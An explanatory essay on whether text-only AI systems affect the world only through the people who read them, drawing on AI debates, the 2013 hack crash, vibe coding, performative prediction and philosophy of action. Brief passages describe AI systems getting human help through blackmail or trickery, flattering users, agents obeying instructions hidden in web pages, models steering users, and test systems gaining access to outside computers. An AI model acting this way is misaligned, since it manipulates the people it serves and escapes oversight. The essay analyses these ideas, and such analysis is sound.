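# Acting on the world through text: AI influence on human behaviour compared with books and media

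## What a text-only AI system is and why its influence is disputed

A text-only AI system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces text for people to read, with no software that carries out what the text says. One example is a program that can only answer cooking questions in a chat window. It affects what happens in a kitchen only if someone reads its answer and then does something they would not otherwise have done. Books, pamphlets, newspapers and broadcasts depend on their audiences in much the same way, so it is natural to compare their influence with that of AI text. However, writers on AI disagree sharply about how powerful this kind of influence is.

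### Language models, chatbots and tools

The text is produced by a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, explains in *The persona selection model* that in the first phase of training the program learns to predict how a document continues from its opening segment, whether the document is a news article, a piece of code or a conversation from an internet forum. The program trains on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and when a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that later predictions improve. The model can then continue any text it is given. It adds one small piece at a time and computes each new piece from the text so far, including the pieces it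 has already added. Anthropic compares the model at this stage to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

Developers turn this into a chatbot by having the model continue a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant". What the person types becomes the User's turn, and the model writes the Assistant's turn, which the software displays. A second phase of training promotes knowledgeable and helpful replies and suppresses useless or harmful ones. Anthropic describes the Assistant, even after this training, as roughly a character in a story that the model generates, though the company is less sure how complete that description is. The story may not match the world. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This was presumably a plausible continuation of the dialogue, but Claude has no body and could not have made the delivery.

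The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. "Text-only" describes the system, since the same model can be limited to a chat window in one product and connected to many other tools in another.

In a tool-using system, software runs the model's text as code, commands or requests. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI agents that have access to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and it calls the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding". One of its examples, Manus AI, can make purchases online. The language model inside such an agent still produces only text, but a program uses that text to place the order. In a text-only system, the same text would only appear on a screen for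 somebody to read. ChatGPT with web access is therefore not a pure text-only system, and neither are many other systems that people call chatbots. They still produce a lot of text for people to read, and the arguments about text-only systems apply unchanged to that text.

### The central claim

The claim at issue is that a system limited to text affects the world only by changing what people do.

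The economist and blogger Noah Smith relied on nearly the same claim in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), where he wrote of large language models (LLMs) that "all they do is talk". He explained three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, that his reasoning had been that if a model can only talk to people, it can destroy humanity only by convincing people to do it or by teaching them how. The claim has to cover both routes. Convincing changes what a person believes or wants, whereas teaching can give someone who already wants the result the means to achieve it, such as instructions for making a weapon, without persuading them of anything.

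"What people do" must also include voting, buying, repeating a rumour and staying at home. On this claim, a reader who changes an opinion but never behaves differently has not changed the rest of the world.

The claim does not extend to tool-using systems, and Smith later decided that he had been mistaken to write "LLMs" in 2023. He thinks he would still have been correct if he had written "chatbots", because a chatbot is a type of interface, and the technology underneath it can do other things, such as write code that computers can run without anyone reading it first. The definition alone does not settle whether even a text-only system can affect the world without going through its readers.

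### Nearly harmless, or powerful

Some writers argue that a text-only AI system can do little damage, because a person must always choose to act on what it writes. Others argue that it could be very powerful, because people run their institutions, money and law through language.

Smith's 2023 post is a good example of the argument that chatbots are harmless. He listed ways humanity might perish, including nuclear war and engineered disease, and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. To start a nuclear war, it would need an officer with the launch codes to ask it whether to fire and then obey, and Smith thought it far likelier that a human would launch the missiles unprompted. A chatbot might teach terrorists to build weapons, but it must have picked up the method from the web, books or papers, where a determined search would also have found it. He pointed out that cults, despots and internet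 trolls already talk people into catastrophe, so any weapon that a persuasive voice can unlock was unsafe before chatbots existed. He added that people would soon notice if a chatbot gave insane advice, because the first people to cut off a leg on its recommendation would put everyone else on guard.

The comparison with a search engine has become the weakest part of the argument. Smith later quoted a report in *Time* on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which researchers had designed to be extremely difficult and practical. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their declared areas of expertise, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. These scores suggest that a chatbot can offer, in plain text, a kind of help that a literature search does not, though they do not prove that a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory.

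Neil Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating prediction from what he calls steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic. Steering requires feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals. Language models, he writes, "have no ability to act in the world". He acknowledges that companies now build agents from them, but replies that the parts which set goals, plan and execute are conventional software that engineers design. This is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the model itself as planning, reasoning and using the tools. Chilson's argument applies better to text-only systems, which do lack actuators. But his Google Maps example somewhat weakens it even there, because drivers follow the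 directions, and if enough of them follow the same ones, the traffic changes.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* makes a more general version of the argument, about who holds resources. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies to win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman did, because enriching uranium and intercepting messages took resources that governments controlled. The review also doubts that any intelligence, however great, could steer an electorate at will, since societies are too complex to predict that well, and it notes that people who suspect one AI system of misleading them can ask another. The review is about hypothetical superintelligent machines in general, but its point about resources applies especially to a text-only system, which would need the consent of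 whoever holds them at every step.

Smith, Chilson and the reviewer are all responding to predictions of human extinction or takeover. Their arguments don't support the much broader conclusion that a text-only AI is "nearly harmless", because a chatbot that could never cause human extinction might still talk someone out of a necessary operation.

The classic statement of the opposite view is *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that first appeared in *The Economist* in April 2023. Harari argues that language is the material of almost all human culture. People created human rights, which are not in our DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money is digital information rather than banknotes, and its value comes from the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it. Harari's examples of financial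 storytellers include Bernie Madoff and Elizabeth Holmes, who created little real value but obtained a great deal of money by talking. If institutions consist of language, a machine that handles language well has access to what holds them together, and it needs no robots. Harari also distinguishes AI from the printing press and the radio, which spread human ideas but produced none of their own.

He returned to the theme at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, where he said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He also responded to the objection that engineers and soldiers change the world by doing things while scholars and politicians merely talk. Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, he said, but building an army requires convincing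 thousands of strangers to cooperate, which people do with words.

Even if law does consist of words, as Harari claims, it does not follow that anyone who is good with words can change it. A judge's ruling binds people because of the judge's office, and a chatbot could produce the identical paragraph with no legal effect. Harari seems to be aware of this gap, since much of his Davos talk was about whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to hold property and file lawsuits. In his 2023 essay he relied more on trust and attachment, arguing that people may come to treat a single AI adviser as an oracle or grow fond of it. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job for publicly claiming in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. The case shows that conversation with a chatbot can precede a damaging decision, but one case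 cannot establish how often this happens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book that Chilson was reviewing, defend a more practical version in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement. An AI system that can interact with users can get outside help by paying them, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. Crime bosses have run their empires from prison in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, although the model had done nothing to organise them beyond its habitual flattery. This is suggestive, but customers protest when companies discontinue all sorts of products, and getting people to ask for something they already enjoy is much easier than getting them to act against their interests. Some of the supplement's other examples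 do not bear on text-only systems, since they concern what an AI system could do with direct access to the internet or to robots.

Both camps can accept the central claim, but they disagree about how much the need for a human decision limits the system's influence. In 2023, Smith saw that need as a safeguard, roughly as strong as the existing safeguards against bad human advice. In Harari's view, everything large, including armies and currencies, has come about through human decisions, so a system that can influence them lacks very little.

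### Persuasion, reach and exposure

Part of the dispute comes from confusing separate questions, which a few definitions help to distinguish. Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving people or otherwise bypassing their judgement. Reach is the number of people who have access to a channel or a message. Exposure is receiving a persuasive message, not just having access to the channel that carries it.

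Take a very ordinary case, one that Harari himself raises when he asks what advertisements are for if people can ask the oracle what to buy. A reader asks a text-only chatbot which vacuum cleaner to get. The reply recommends a particular model and gives reasons, such as its price and how well it copes with pet hair. The reader finds the reasons good and buys it. (Had the reply invented the test results it cited, this would have been manipulation, with the same vacuum cleaner in the cupboard at the end.)

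When a reader buys a product that a chatbot recommended, it is disputed whether the chatbot did anything. One could argue that recommending is a kind of action, that the purchase is the reader's act alone, or that the company behind the chatbot acted through it. Sales figures cannot settle the question, because all three views are compatible with the same sale. The number of people who asked doesn't settle it either, because if a single recommendation is not an action, repeating it a million times does not make it one.

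How strongly the reply influenced the reader depends on what the reader would have done without it. The reader may have already chosen that model and wanted reassurance, in which case the reply did not affect the purchase. Measuring the effect would require comparing the purchases of shoppers who received the recommendation with those of similar shoppers who did not.

A chatbot's influence also depends on how many people consult it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 shoppers ask one chatbot about vacuum cleaners and it changes what half of them buy, while a million shoppers ask another and it changes what 1% of them buy. The second chatbot is less persuasive, but it changes 10,000 purchases and the first changes only 100. Counting everyone with access to a chatbot would not reveal this difference, because most of them will never ask it about vacuum cleaners and so will not be exposed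 to its advice. Simon bases much of his scepticism on this point. He accepts the experimental evidence that chatbots can persuade the people who sit down with them, and calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is difficult to get somebody's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

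## Whether text affects the world only through people

The claim that a text-only system affects the world only through people rests on a short argument:

1. The system's output is text.
2. Text does nothing until someone reads it.
3. The readers are people.
4. Therefore, every effect of the output passes through a person's decision.

A text-only system's output is text by definition. The other two premises are empirical claims, and either could be false. The conclusion also goes slightly beyond the premises, since people can read something and react to it without deciding anything.

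Unread text probably does nothing beyond taking up a little storage space. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani relied on a similar idea in 1954, when they distinguished private predictions, which cannot change events, from public ones, which can. But the reader does not have to be a person. A language model takes in its own output as it writes, before any person sees it. This is a minor exception because it only results in more text, but other software can also take in text and do more with it.

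### Four pathways

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, dispute the common view that language models are passive. They list four ways a model's output affects the world: it appears on web pages, users ask for plans and carry them out, other software takes it as input, and it influences how people think.

Plans fit the "only through people" claim best. A user who asks for a training schedule and follows it has decided to follow it, even if the schedule is bad. If Anyone Builds It describes hundreds of people who turned up for a non-existent Halloween parade because of a language model, and they too chose to go.

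A change in how someone thinks usually involves no decision. A person who learns a new concept from a chatbot may start to see their job or marriage differently without choosing to, and a false diagnosis can keep someone awake all night. These effects still occur within a person, and they spread further only when that person says or does something.

Whether a web page affects the world only through people depends on who or what publishes it and uses it afterwards. A person may post it, or a program may post it automatically. Once it is online, it is available to human visitors, search engines, AI agents and companies that collect training data.

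Text that goes straight into other software can have effects without a human decision at the time. Kulveit and colleagues mention models that serve as "glue code" between programs. A model might, for instance, turn customers' emails into entries that a second program files, with nobody reading the entries. This is a tool-using system, which the claim never covered, but text from a text-only system can also end up in software later, through connections that its developer never made.

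### When trading programs take in the news

On 23 April 2013, at 1:07 p.m., the Twitter account of the Associated Press falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that a member of the group, which supported the Syrian government, had broken into the account. The US stock market fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes and recovered about as quickly. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) puts the temporary loss at $130 billion.

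Trading programs could already process news by then. Fortune (2013) explains that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold services that tagged the words in an article and gave each a sentiment score. The total showed whether the news was good or bad for a company or the whole market, and a trading program could buy or sell on the result. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House" and "injured" would presumably score very badly. Since 2009, another supplier had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs.

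Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, concluded that humans made the first trades in response to the false tweet and that programs then joined the selling, perhaps faster than usual because they had already processed the bad news. He told Fortune that the first high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, and most respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*, a blog post that cites the *Wall Street Journal*, instead attributes the selling to programs that read the tweet.

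Hunsader's timing argument is good evidence against the simplest explanation, though it cannot show what each program did. Karppi and Crawford (2016), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, point out that causal claims are difficult because the algorithms were proprietary and the crash was very fast. A false report in April 2025 that President Trump might pause his tariffs for 90 days calls for similar caution. Share prices soared, but PolitiFact found that they had started climbing at 10:09 a.m., two minutes before the first posts it identified on X.

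The 2013 crash is therefore not a clear counterexample, since human decisions came first if Hunsader is right. But it is still a problem for the claim that text affects the world only through people, because much of the selling probably came from programs whose owners made no decision about the tweet. They had decided earlier to let a program trade for them on a whole class of future events. As far as anyone has alleged, human hackers posted the tweet, but a program that scores words would treat the same words from a chatbot in the same way.

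### When one model processes another's text

AI agents make this kind of case more common because they can respond to almost any text, not just a fixed list of words. Suppose a text-only chatbot writes a glowing description of a hotel, and the owner posts it online without checking it. A traveller's AI agent finds the page, compares it with others and books a room. The owner decided to publish the description and the traveller decided to use an agent, but no person read the description and chose the hotel because of it.

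The chatbot's text led to a booking only because the agent had a tool for making one. Stein (2026) makes the same point in *How are AI agents used?* about hostile instructions hidden in web pages. An agent is more likely to encounter such instructions if it has access to the open web, but it can follow an instruction to send money only if it has a tool that sends money. Some program must still turn the text into an action, as a human reader would have to.

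### When users run code without reading it

When a text-only chatbot writes a computer program and the user copies it into another window and runs it, the effect seems to pass through a person, but that person may not have read the code. Many people now practise "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as describing what one wants in ordinary language and then checking the result by running the code rather than reading it.

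Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Many of the people described skipped testing, used the output unchanged or asked the AI tool to check its own work. The researchers looked specifically for examples of this behaviour, so their collection cannot show how common it is. A survey by the software company Sonar, reported in TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*, gives some idea. It found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's saved code). However, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that 9 of the 13 experienced developers it observed carefully reviewed every change.

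Suppose that a user asks for a program to tidy up a folder of photographs, runs it unread and loses the originals. The user decided to run a program, but did not decide to delete the photographs and would have refused if asked. It remains true that the text had its effect by changing what a person did. What is missing is the safeguard that people usually have in mind when they say that a human must always choose, namely somebody who considers what the text will do and can reject it. Here the user did roughly what a connecting program does in a tool-using system. (Who is to blame for the lost photographs is a separate question.)

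### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Text can have an effect without recommending or instructing anything. A traffic service's forecast of a quiet road can fill that road with drivers. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are about.

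The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with authority and reach would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present their answer with a response function R, which gives the outcome *y* that follows when someone publishes the forecast *ŷ*:

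*y* = R(*ŷ*)

A published forecast *ŷ* comes true if *ŷ* = R(*ŷ*), where R(*ŷ*) is the outcome after *ŷ* is published. On an invented road, where 0 means empty and 1 means full, R(*ŷ*) might be 0.8 − 0.6*ŷ*. If a traffic service forecasts 0.2, more drivers choose the road and it ends up 0.68 full. If it forecasts 0.8, drivers avoid the road and it ends up 0.32 full. A forecast of 0.5 comes true. Such a forecast always exists when the outcome lies between fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast, but there may be none if all the drivers switch roads at some threshold. Accuracy is therefore no evidence that a forecast had no influence, since the road might have been 0.7 full if the service had published nothing.

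Most of the standard examples work through people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) mentions election predictions that influence turnout and economic forecasts that influence market prices. A chatbot that told a bank's customers the bank was about to fail could help cause the failure by prompting them to withdraw their money. The video service is different because its software chooses what to display before the visitor chooses what to watch. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far when it describes a model's predictions as performative whenever they concern people. A prediction that nobody sees and no program uses stays private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense and changes nothing.

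### Can a model perceive what its text has done?

Kulveit and colleagues base their view of language models on active inference, a theory of how brains work. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by changing the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold or turn on the heating.

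The researchers argue that a language model's outputs correspond to actions in this theory, because they affect the world and some of the effects eventually appear in text the model receives. On this view, every token (a small piece of text) is a "micro-action". This broad sense of "action" leaves open whether influencing a person counts as acting in the ordinary sense. The researchers thought that a model differs from a living thing mainly in perception. If a chatbot suggests a bread recipe and the loaf comes out flat, the model receives no information about the loaf unless somebody supplies it. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not feed back into that training.

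Several developments have since narrowed the gap. Some chatbots already had web search in 2023, and Kulveit and colleagues counted it as a minimal version of feedback. A search can return a page describing what happened after an earlier answer, if somebody has written one. Memory lets a system use what the user said in earlier conversations. A coding agent gets much faster feedback, since it can run its code and receive the error message within seconds.

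Feedback can also reach a model through training. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three routes, each with a tighter feedback loop than the last: a model's published text enters its successor's training data, developers train later versions on users' conversations, or a model learns continuously from users' responses. Training on conversations now happens with some users' permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) refers to accounts that have opted in to the use of their data for training. The Donders Institute's *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?* describes users as the chatbot's "sensors and effectors", because they carry out its suggestions and their reactions later become data. People can therefore carry a text-only system's effects into the world and bring information back to it.

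Kulveit and colleagues also predict that closing the loop would lead models to change the world so that it matches their predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's mathematics helps to show when this might happen. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) the data that the world produces when each is in use. Risk is the average prediction error. The error of θ once it is in use is then

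Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the error on today's data, which a developer can reduce by ordinary learning. The part inside the brackets is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on the data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "steering". For example, a music service could predict its listeners better by learning their tastes or by pushing them towards more predictable ones.

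Ordinary retraining fits the new model to existing data, so it does not directly reward a model for changing the next batch. The prediction is therefore fairly weak for a model that simply trains on web pages containing its predecessor's text. It is more plausible for a model that learns continuously from users' responses, because a reply could score better by changing how users respond.

### The claim that survives

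Whether a system is text-only depends on how it is deployed, and in 2026 companies deploy many leading models with tools. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that directly change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure because developers may never use the tools they download, but the change is large.

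People often still supervise these systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls in its sample, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The company's own model made these classifications, and a human could be involved without checking each action. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were approving by reflex. In August 2026 it began replacing these requests with an automated check by default on most of its subscription plans. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that AI systems under test had gained access to outside organisations' computers.

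The claim that text affects the world only through people still holds for deployments in which only people read the text. Such a system changes things beyond its readers only through what they do, whether or not they think about it first. A cooking chatbot meets this condition if its users read the recipes and cook from them. It stops meeting the condition if someone connects it to the oven or pastes its answers unread into a program that orders the groceries.

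## When getting others to act is itself an action

A text-only system can affect the world beyond its readers only through what those readers do. The same is true of people when they only talk or write, and nearly everyone would agree that a general who orders an attack has done something, even though the soldiers do the fighting. It is harder to explain exactly what the general has done, and whether the same explanation covers an adviser, a liar or a manual writer. Philosophers of action mostly worked out their answers using examples such as moving a finger, flipping a switch or pulling a trigger, but much of what they concluded also applies to speech.

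### Basic actions and the accordion effect

People do most things by doing something else. They move a stone by pushing it, and turn on a light by flicking a switch. In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that not every action can depend on an earlier one, since someone who always had to do another thing first could never start. He concluded that people must perform some actions directly, such as moving a hand, and called these "basic actions".

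Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, agreed that some actions are basic but counted actions differently. In one of his examples, a queen moves her hand, empties a vial of poison into the king's ear and kills him. Danto would treat the hand movement and the killing as separate actions and say that the movement caused the killing. Davidson replied that once the queen has moved her hand she has nothing left to do, because the poison does the rest. In his view, she performed one action, and "moved her hand", "emptied the vial" and "killed the king" all describe it. He concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, though he counted standing still and making a decision as movements.

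Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of an action can include its consequences or leave them out. If a man turns a key and the opening door startles Smith to death, then he turned the key, opened the door, startled Smith and killed him. Davidson took the effect to be a mark of agency, because it does not apply to objects. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, we would say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did.

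The stretching has to start from something intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". Many philosophers accept some such link between action and intention, though they find it difficult to spell out. In Davidson's example, someone who empties a cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, when it actually holds coffee, has performed the action of spilling the coffee without meaning to spill coffee. If somebody else jogs the person's hand and the coffee spills, the person has not acted. Similarly, a speaker who means to compliment a listener but gives offence has performed the action of offending them, while a man who mutters an insult in his sleep has not acted at all.

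Davidson's view has an odd consequence for actions that take effect slowly. If the queen's killing of the king is just the movement of her hand, she killed him before he died, and a commander who posted an order on Monday started a battle on Monday, even if the troops attacked on Friday. A defender can reply that the commander's action was over on Monday but could not yet be described as starting a battle, much as a house becomes a president's birthplace only decades after the birth. This reply seems adequate, and it suits writing because authors usually finish long before anyone reads their work.

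Leiter Reports (2011) attributes a rival view to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, on which walking, eating, greeting and writing are actions that themselves extend beyond the body, rather than bodily movements plus the events they cause. Writing a letter is an action on either view, so the disagreement matters little here. The difficult question is whether the accordion effect still applies when the result depends on another person's decision.

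Davidson considered this only in a footnote. Suppose Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith also acts intentionally. Nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. Davidson thought his account could still hold despite this disagreement, as long as we can say Jones caused Clifford's death. The choice of verb seems to matter a lot. Christopher Wren built St Paul's Cathedral without laying the stones himself, but a woman who persuades her brother to swim the English Channel has not swum it. "Swim" and "shoot" describe what a particular body does, while "build" and "kill" describe a result, which several people can bring about in different ways.

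### What people do with words

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin gave a useful account of the verbs people use for speech. He noticed that English speakers contrast men of words with men of action, as if speaking were not an action, but also contrast merely thinking something with actually saying it, as if speaking were one. He resolved this by separating three things a speaker does at once.

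J. L. Austin's example is a man who says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words with their meaning, using "her" to refer to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is what the man does in saying them, which might be to order, urge or advise the hearer to shoot. The perlocutionary act is what he brings about by saying them, such as persuading the hearer or getting him to shoot her. These distinctions now have something like canonical status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

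An illocutionary act depends on convention and on the hearer's understanding, but not on the hearer's obedience. A general has given an order once the soldiers hear the words and take them as an order, even if they all refuse. A passer-by could shout the same words without ordering anything. Similarly, someone can argue without convincing anyone. Austin's rough linguistic test for separating such acts from their effects is that people can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that" but not "I convince you that" or "I alarm you that".

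Influencing what someone does by speaking to them is a perlocutionary act, and a speaker can perform one without intending to. A person may try to warn a friend and only alarm him, or may innocently deter someone else by mentioning what would happen if he went ahead.

When a hearer carries out a speaker's order, Austin thinks the hearer performs a second act, which the speaker's act cannot include. The speaker can still usually say "I got him to", and this does ascribe an act to the speaker. For Austin, "I got him to obey" differs from "I ordered him and he obeyed" because it suggests that the speaker also used something else, such as an inducement or a good deal of personal pressure. In a footnote he adds that words cause things through the conventions of language, by one person's influence on another, and not in the way that a push does. He suspects that this was the original sense of "cause".

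This position is attractive because it separates two acts. The hearer shot her, and the speaker got him to do it. We can acknowledge that the speaker did something without claiming that the speaker fired the gun.

### The argument from free choice

Someone who denies that influencing people is a kind of action can argue that another person's free choice starts a new causal chain. On this view, the reader of a text freely chooses whether to follow it, so what happens next is the reader's doing, not the writer's.

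The idea of a new causal chain is familiar in law, where an intervening act is another person's choice that stands between a cause and its outcome. Its best-known defenders are the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote *Causation in the Law*. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* explain that too many things are necessary for an event to count them all as its causes. A stabbing in a restaurant might not have happened if the waiter had not put a knife on the table, but the waiter did not cause the stabbing. A breeze that spreads a forest fire is part of the circumstances, and whoever lit the fire caused the damage. If a stranger then pours petrol on the flames, the stranger caused the extra damage.

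Hart and Honoré thought that a person's intervention breaks the causal chain only if it is "free, deliberate, and informed", a phrase quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021). The person must also mean to exploit a situation that someone else created, and must not be working with that other person. Someone who acts in ignorance, under duress or without a fair choice does not break the chain.

They believed that the law shares these distinctions with ordinary life, so, as Lipton reports in *Causation outside law*, they thought juries were suited to decide such questions using their everyday notion of a cause. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds their emphasis on choice well-founded. But such experiments can only show how people pick out one cause from many, often to blame somebody. They do not establish that free choices have no earlier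 causes. Glanville Williams, who defended a particularly strict version of the doctrine in criminal law, said that it was not a scientific theory and that human behaviour can be studied as subject to causal influences.

Feinberg rejected the doctrine's underlying idea that an act must belong entirely to one person or entirely to another. He saw nothing mysterious in causing someone to act voluntarily. He compared influence to pulling a trigger. If the slightest touch sets a person off, the explanation lies mostly in that person's own character. If it took an enormous push to move someone who would otherwise have resisted, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed. Feinberg also held that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the earlier person's connection to the result. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends a version of this view, partly because the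 "free, deliberate, and informed" formula fits court decisions badly (the House of Lords once applied it to a drug addict who injected himself).

Feinberg's view is hard to apply precisely, because how expectable a choice must be, or how hard the push must be, is a matter of judgement in each case. Hart and Honoré's rule is easier to apply, though less so than it first appears, because they allowed two exceptions. The first covers people who provide an opportunity that others commonly exploit, for example by leaving a car unlocked where thieves are common. The second covers people who give someone a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading them. Even if the recipient then acts quite voluntarily, the person who gave the reason has "induced" or "procured" the act. The second exception is a problem for anyone who wants to use Hart and Honoré's principle against influence in general,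 because giving reasons is one of the main ways writers influence readers.

### Five cases

When a general orders an attack on a hill, it is doubtful that the soldiers choose freely, since a soldier who refuses may go to prison. Even if every soldier attacks willingly, they are working together with the general, so by Hart and Honoré's own criteria their choices would not break the causal chain. Historians accordingly write that a general took a hill, even if the general was miles away.

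Suppose a man knows the ice on a lake is thin but tells a skater it is thick, and she skates out and falls through. Nobody forced her to skate, but her choice was not an informed one, and she would have stayed on the bank if he had told her the truth. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a similar case, in which a false friend encourages a weak swimmer to go out to sea and promises help he does not intend to give. The promise makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believes. The victim's choice does not relieve the liar of responsibility in either case, and if the skater drowns, it seems natural to say that the man killed her.

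If the man had mistakenly believed that the ice was thick, the skater would have been just as ignorant of the danger, and his words would still have caused her to go out on the ice. But he would not have meant to mislead her, so he would bear much less of the blame. A speaker can therefore be partly responsible for the result of an uninformed choice without being a manipulator.

The argument from free choice is strongest when the influence is honest advice. A woman asks a friend whether to accept a job in Lisbon. The friend, who knows the city and her finances, explains the case for and against and recommends that she go. She thinks about it for a fortnight and goes. The argument shows only that she made a free and well-informed choice and that the friend did not move to Lisbon. But advising her was an action, and if the advice made the difference, so was persuading her to go. To conclude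 that the friend did nothing, the argument needs a further premise, that a person who did not do what the hearer did cannot have done anything by influencing the hearer. There seems to be no good reason to accept that premise.

Someone who writes a manual on fitting door locks has a weaker connection to what readers do. The reader already wanted a lock on the door, and the writer, who doesn't know the reader, supplied only the method. The writer is rather like the waiter with the knife. The connection is stronger if a mistake in the steps makes the door jam, because the reader did not choose that result. It is also stronger if the manual explains how to pick locks and the writer knows that burglars are buying it, since Hart and Honoré's exception for opportunities might then apply.

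A crime boss who orders a rival's death by message from prison does nothing but write. On Davidson's view, though, the gunman does nothing but move a finger, and writing is just as physical. The boss differs from the gunman because his plan depends on someone who could refuse. The gunman's choice may be free, deliberate and informed, but the two men are working together, and the boss has probably paid him. Even Williams, who held that only the last person to choose freely is responsible for the result, added that this person's accomplices are responsible too. The boss had his rival killed, even though someone else fired the gun. His messages have this power only because of his money, his reputation and the loyalty of people he recruited earlier, and the same words from a prisoner without these advantages would achieve nothing.

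### Command, persuasion, manipulation and instruction

The cases differ largely in how much of the choice the speaker leaves to the hearer.

People given a command decide only whether to obey it. Soldiers ordered to attack a hill do not need to know why it matters, because their reason for attacking is the general's order. If the general had named a different hill, they would have had the same reason to attack that one. A commander can therefore choose almost freely among outcomes, within the limits of what subordinates will tolerate.

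Persuasion leaves the decision entirely to the hearer. The woman with the job offer can check her friend's claims about rents in Lisbon, ask somebody else, or decide she cares more about something the friend didn't mention. A persuader who wants a particular outcome must find reasons for it that the hearer will accept, and for some outcomes no such reasons may exist.

A manipulator interferes with what the hearer's decision depends on, even though the hearer still appears to make it. Usually this means giving the hearer false information, as with the ice. But a manipulator can also leave the facts about the choice untouched and undermine the person who has to make it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a criminal case in which a man who stood to inherit encouraged his victim to drink himself to death. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but he didn't know why the man wanted him to drink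 so much, and the man had spent months secretly drugging him to make him doubt his own sanity.

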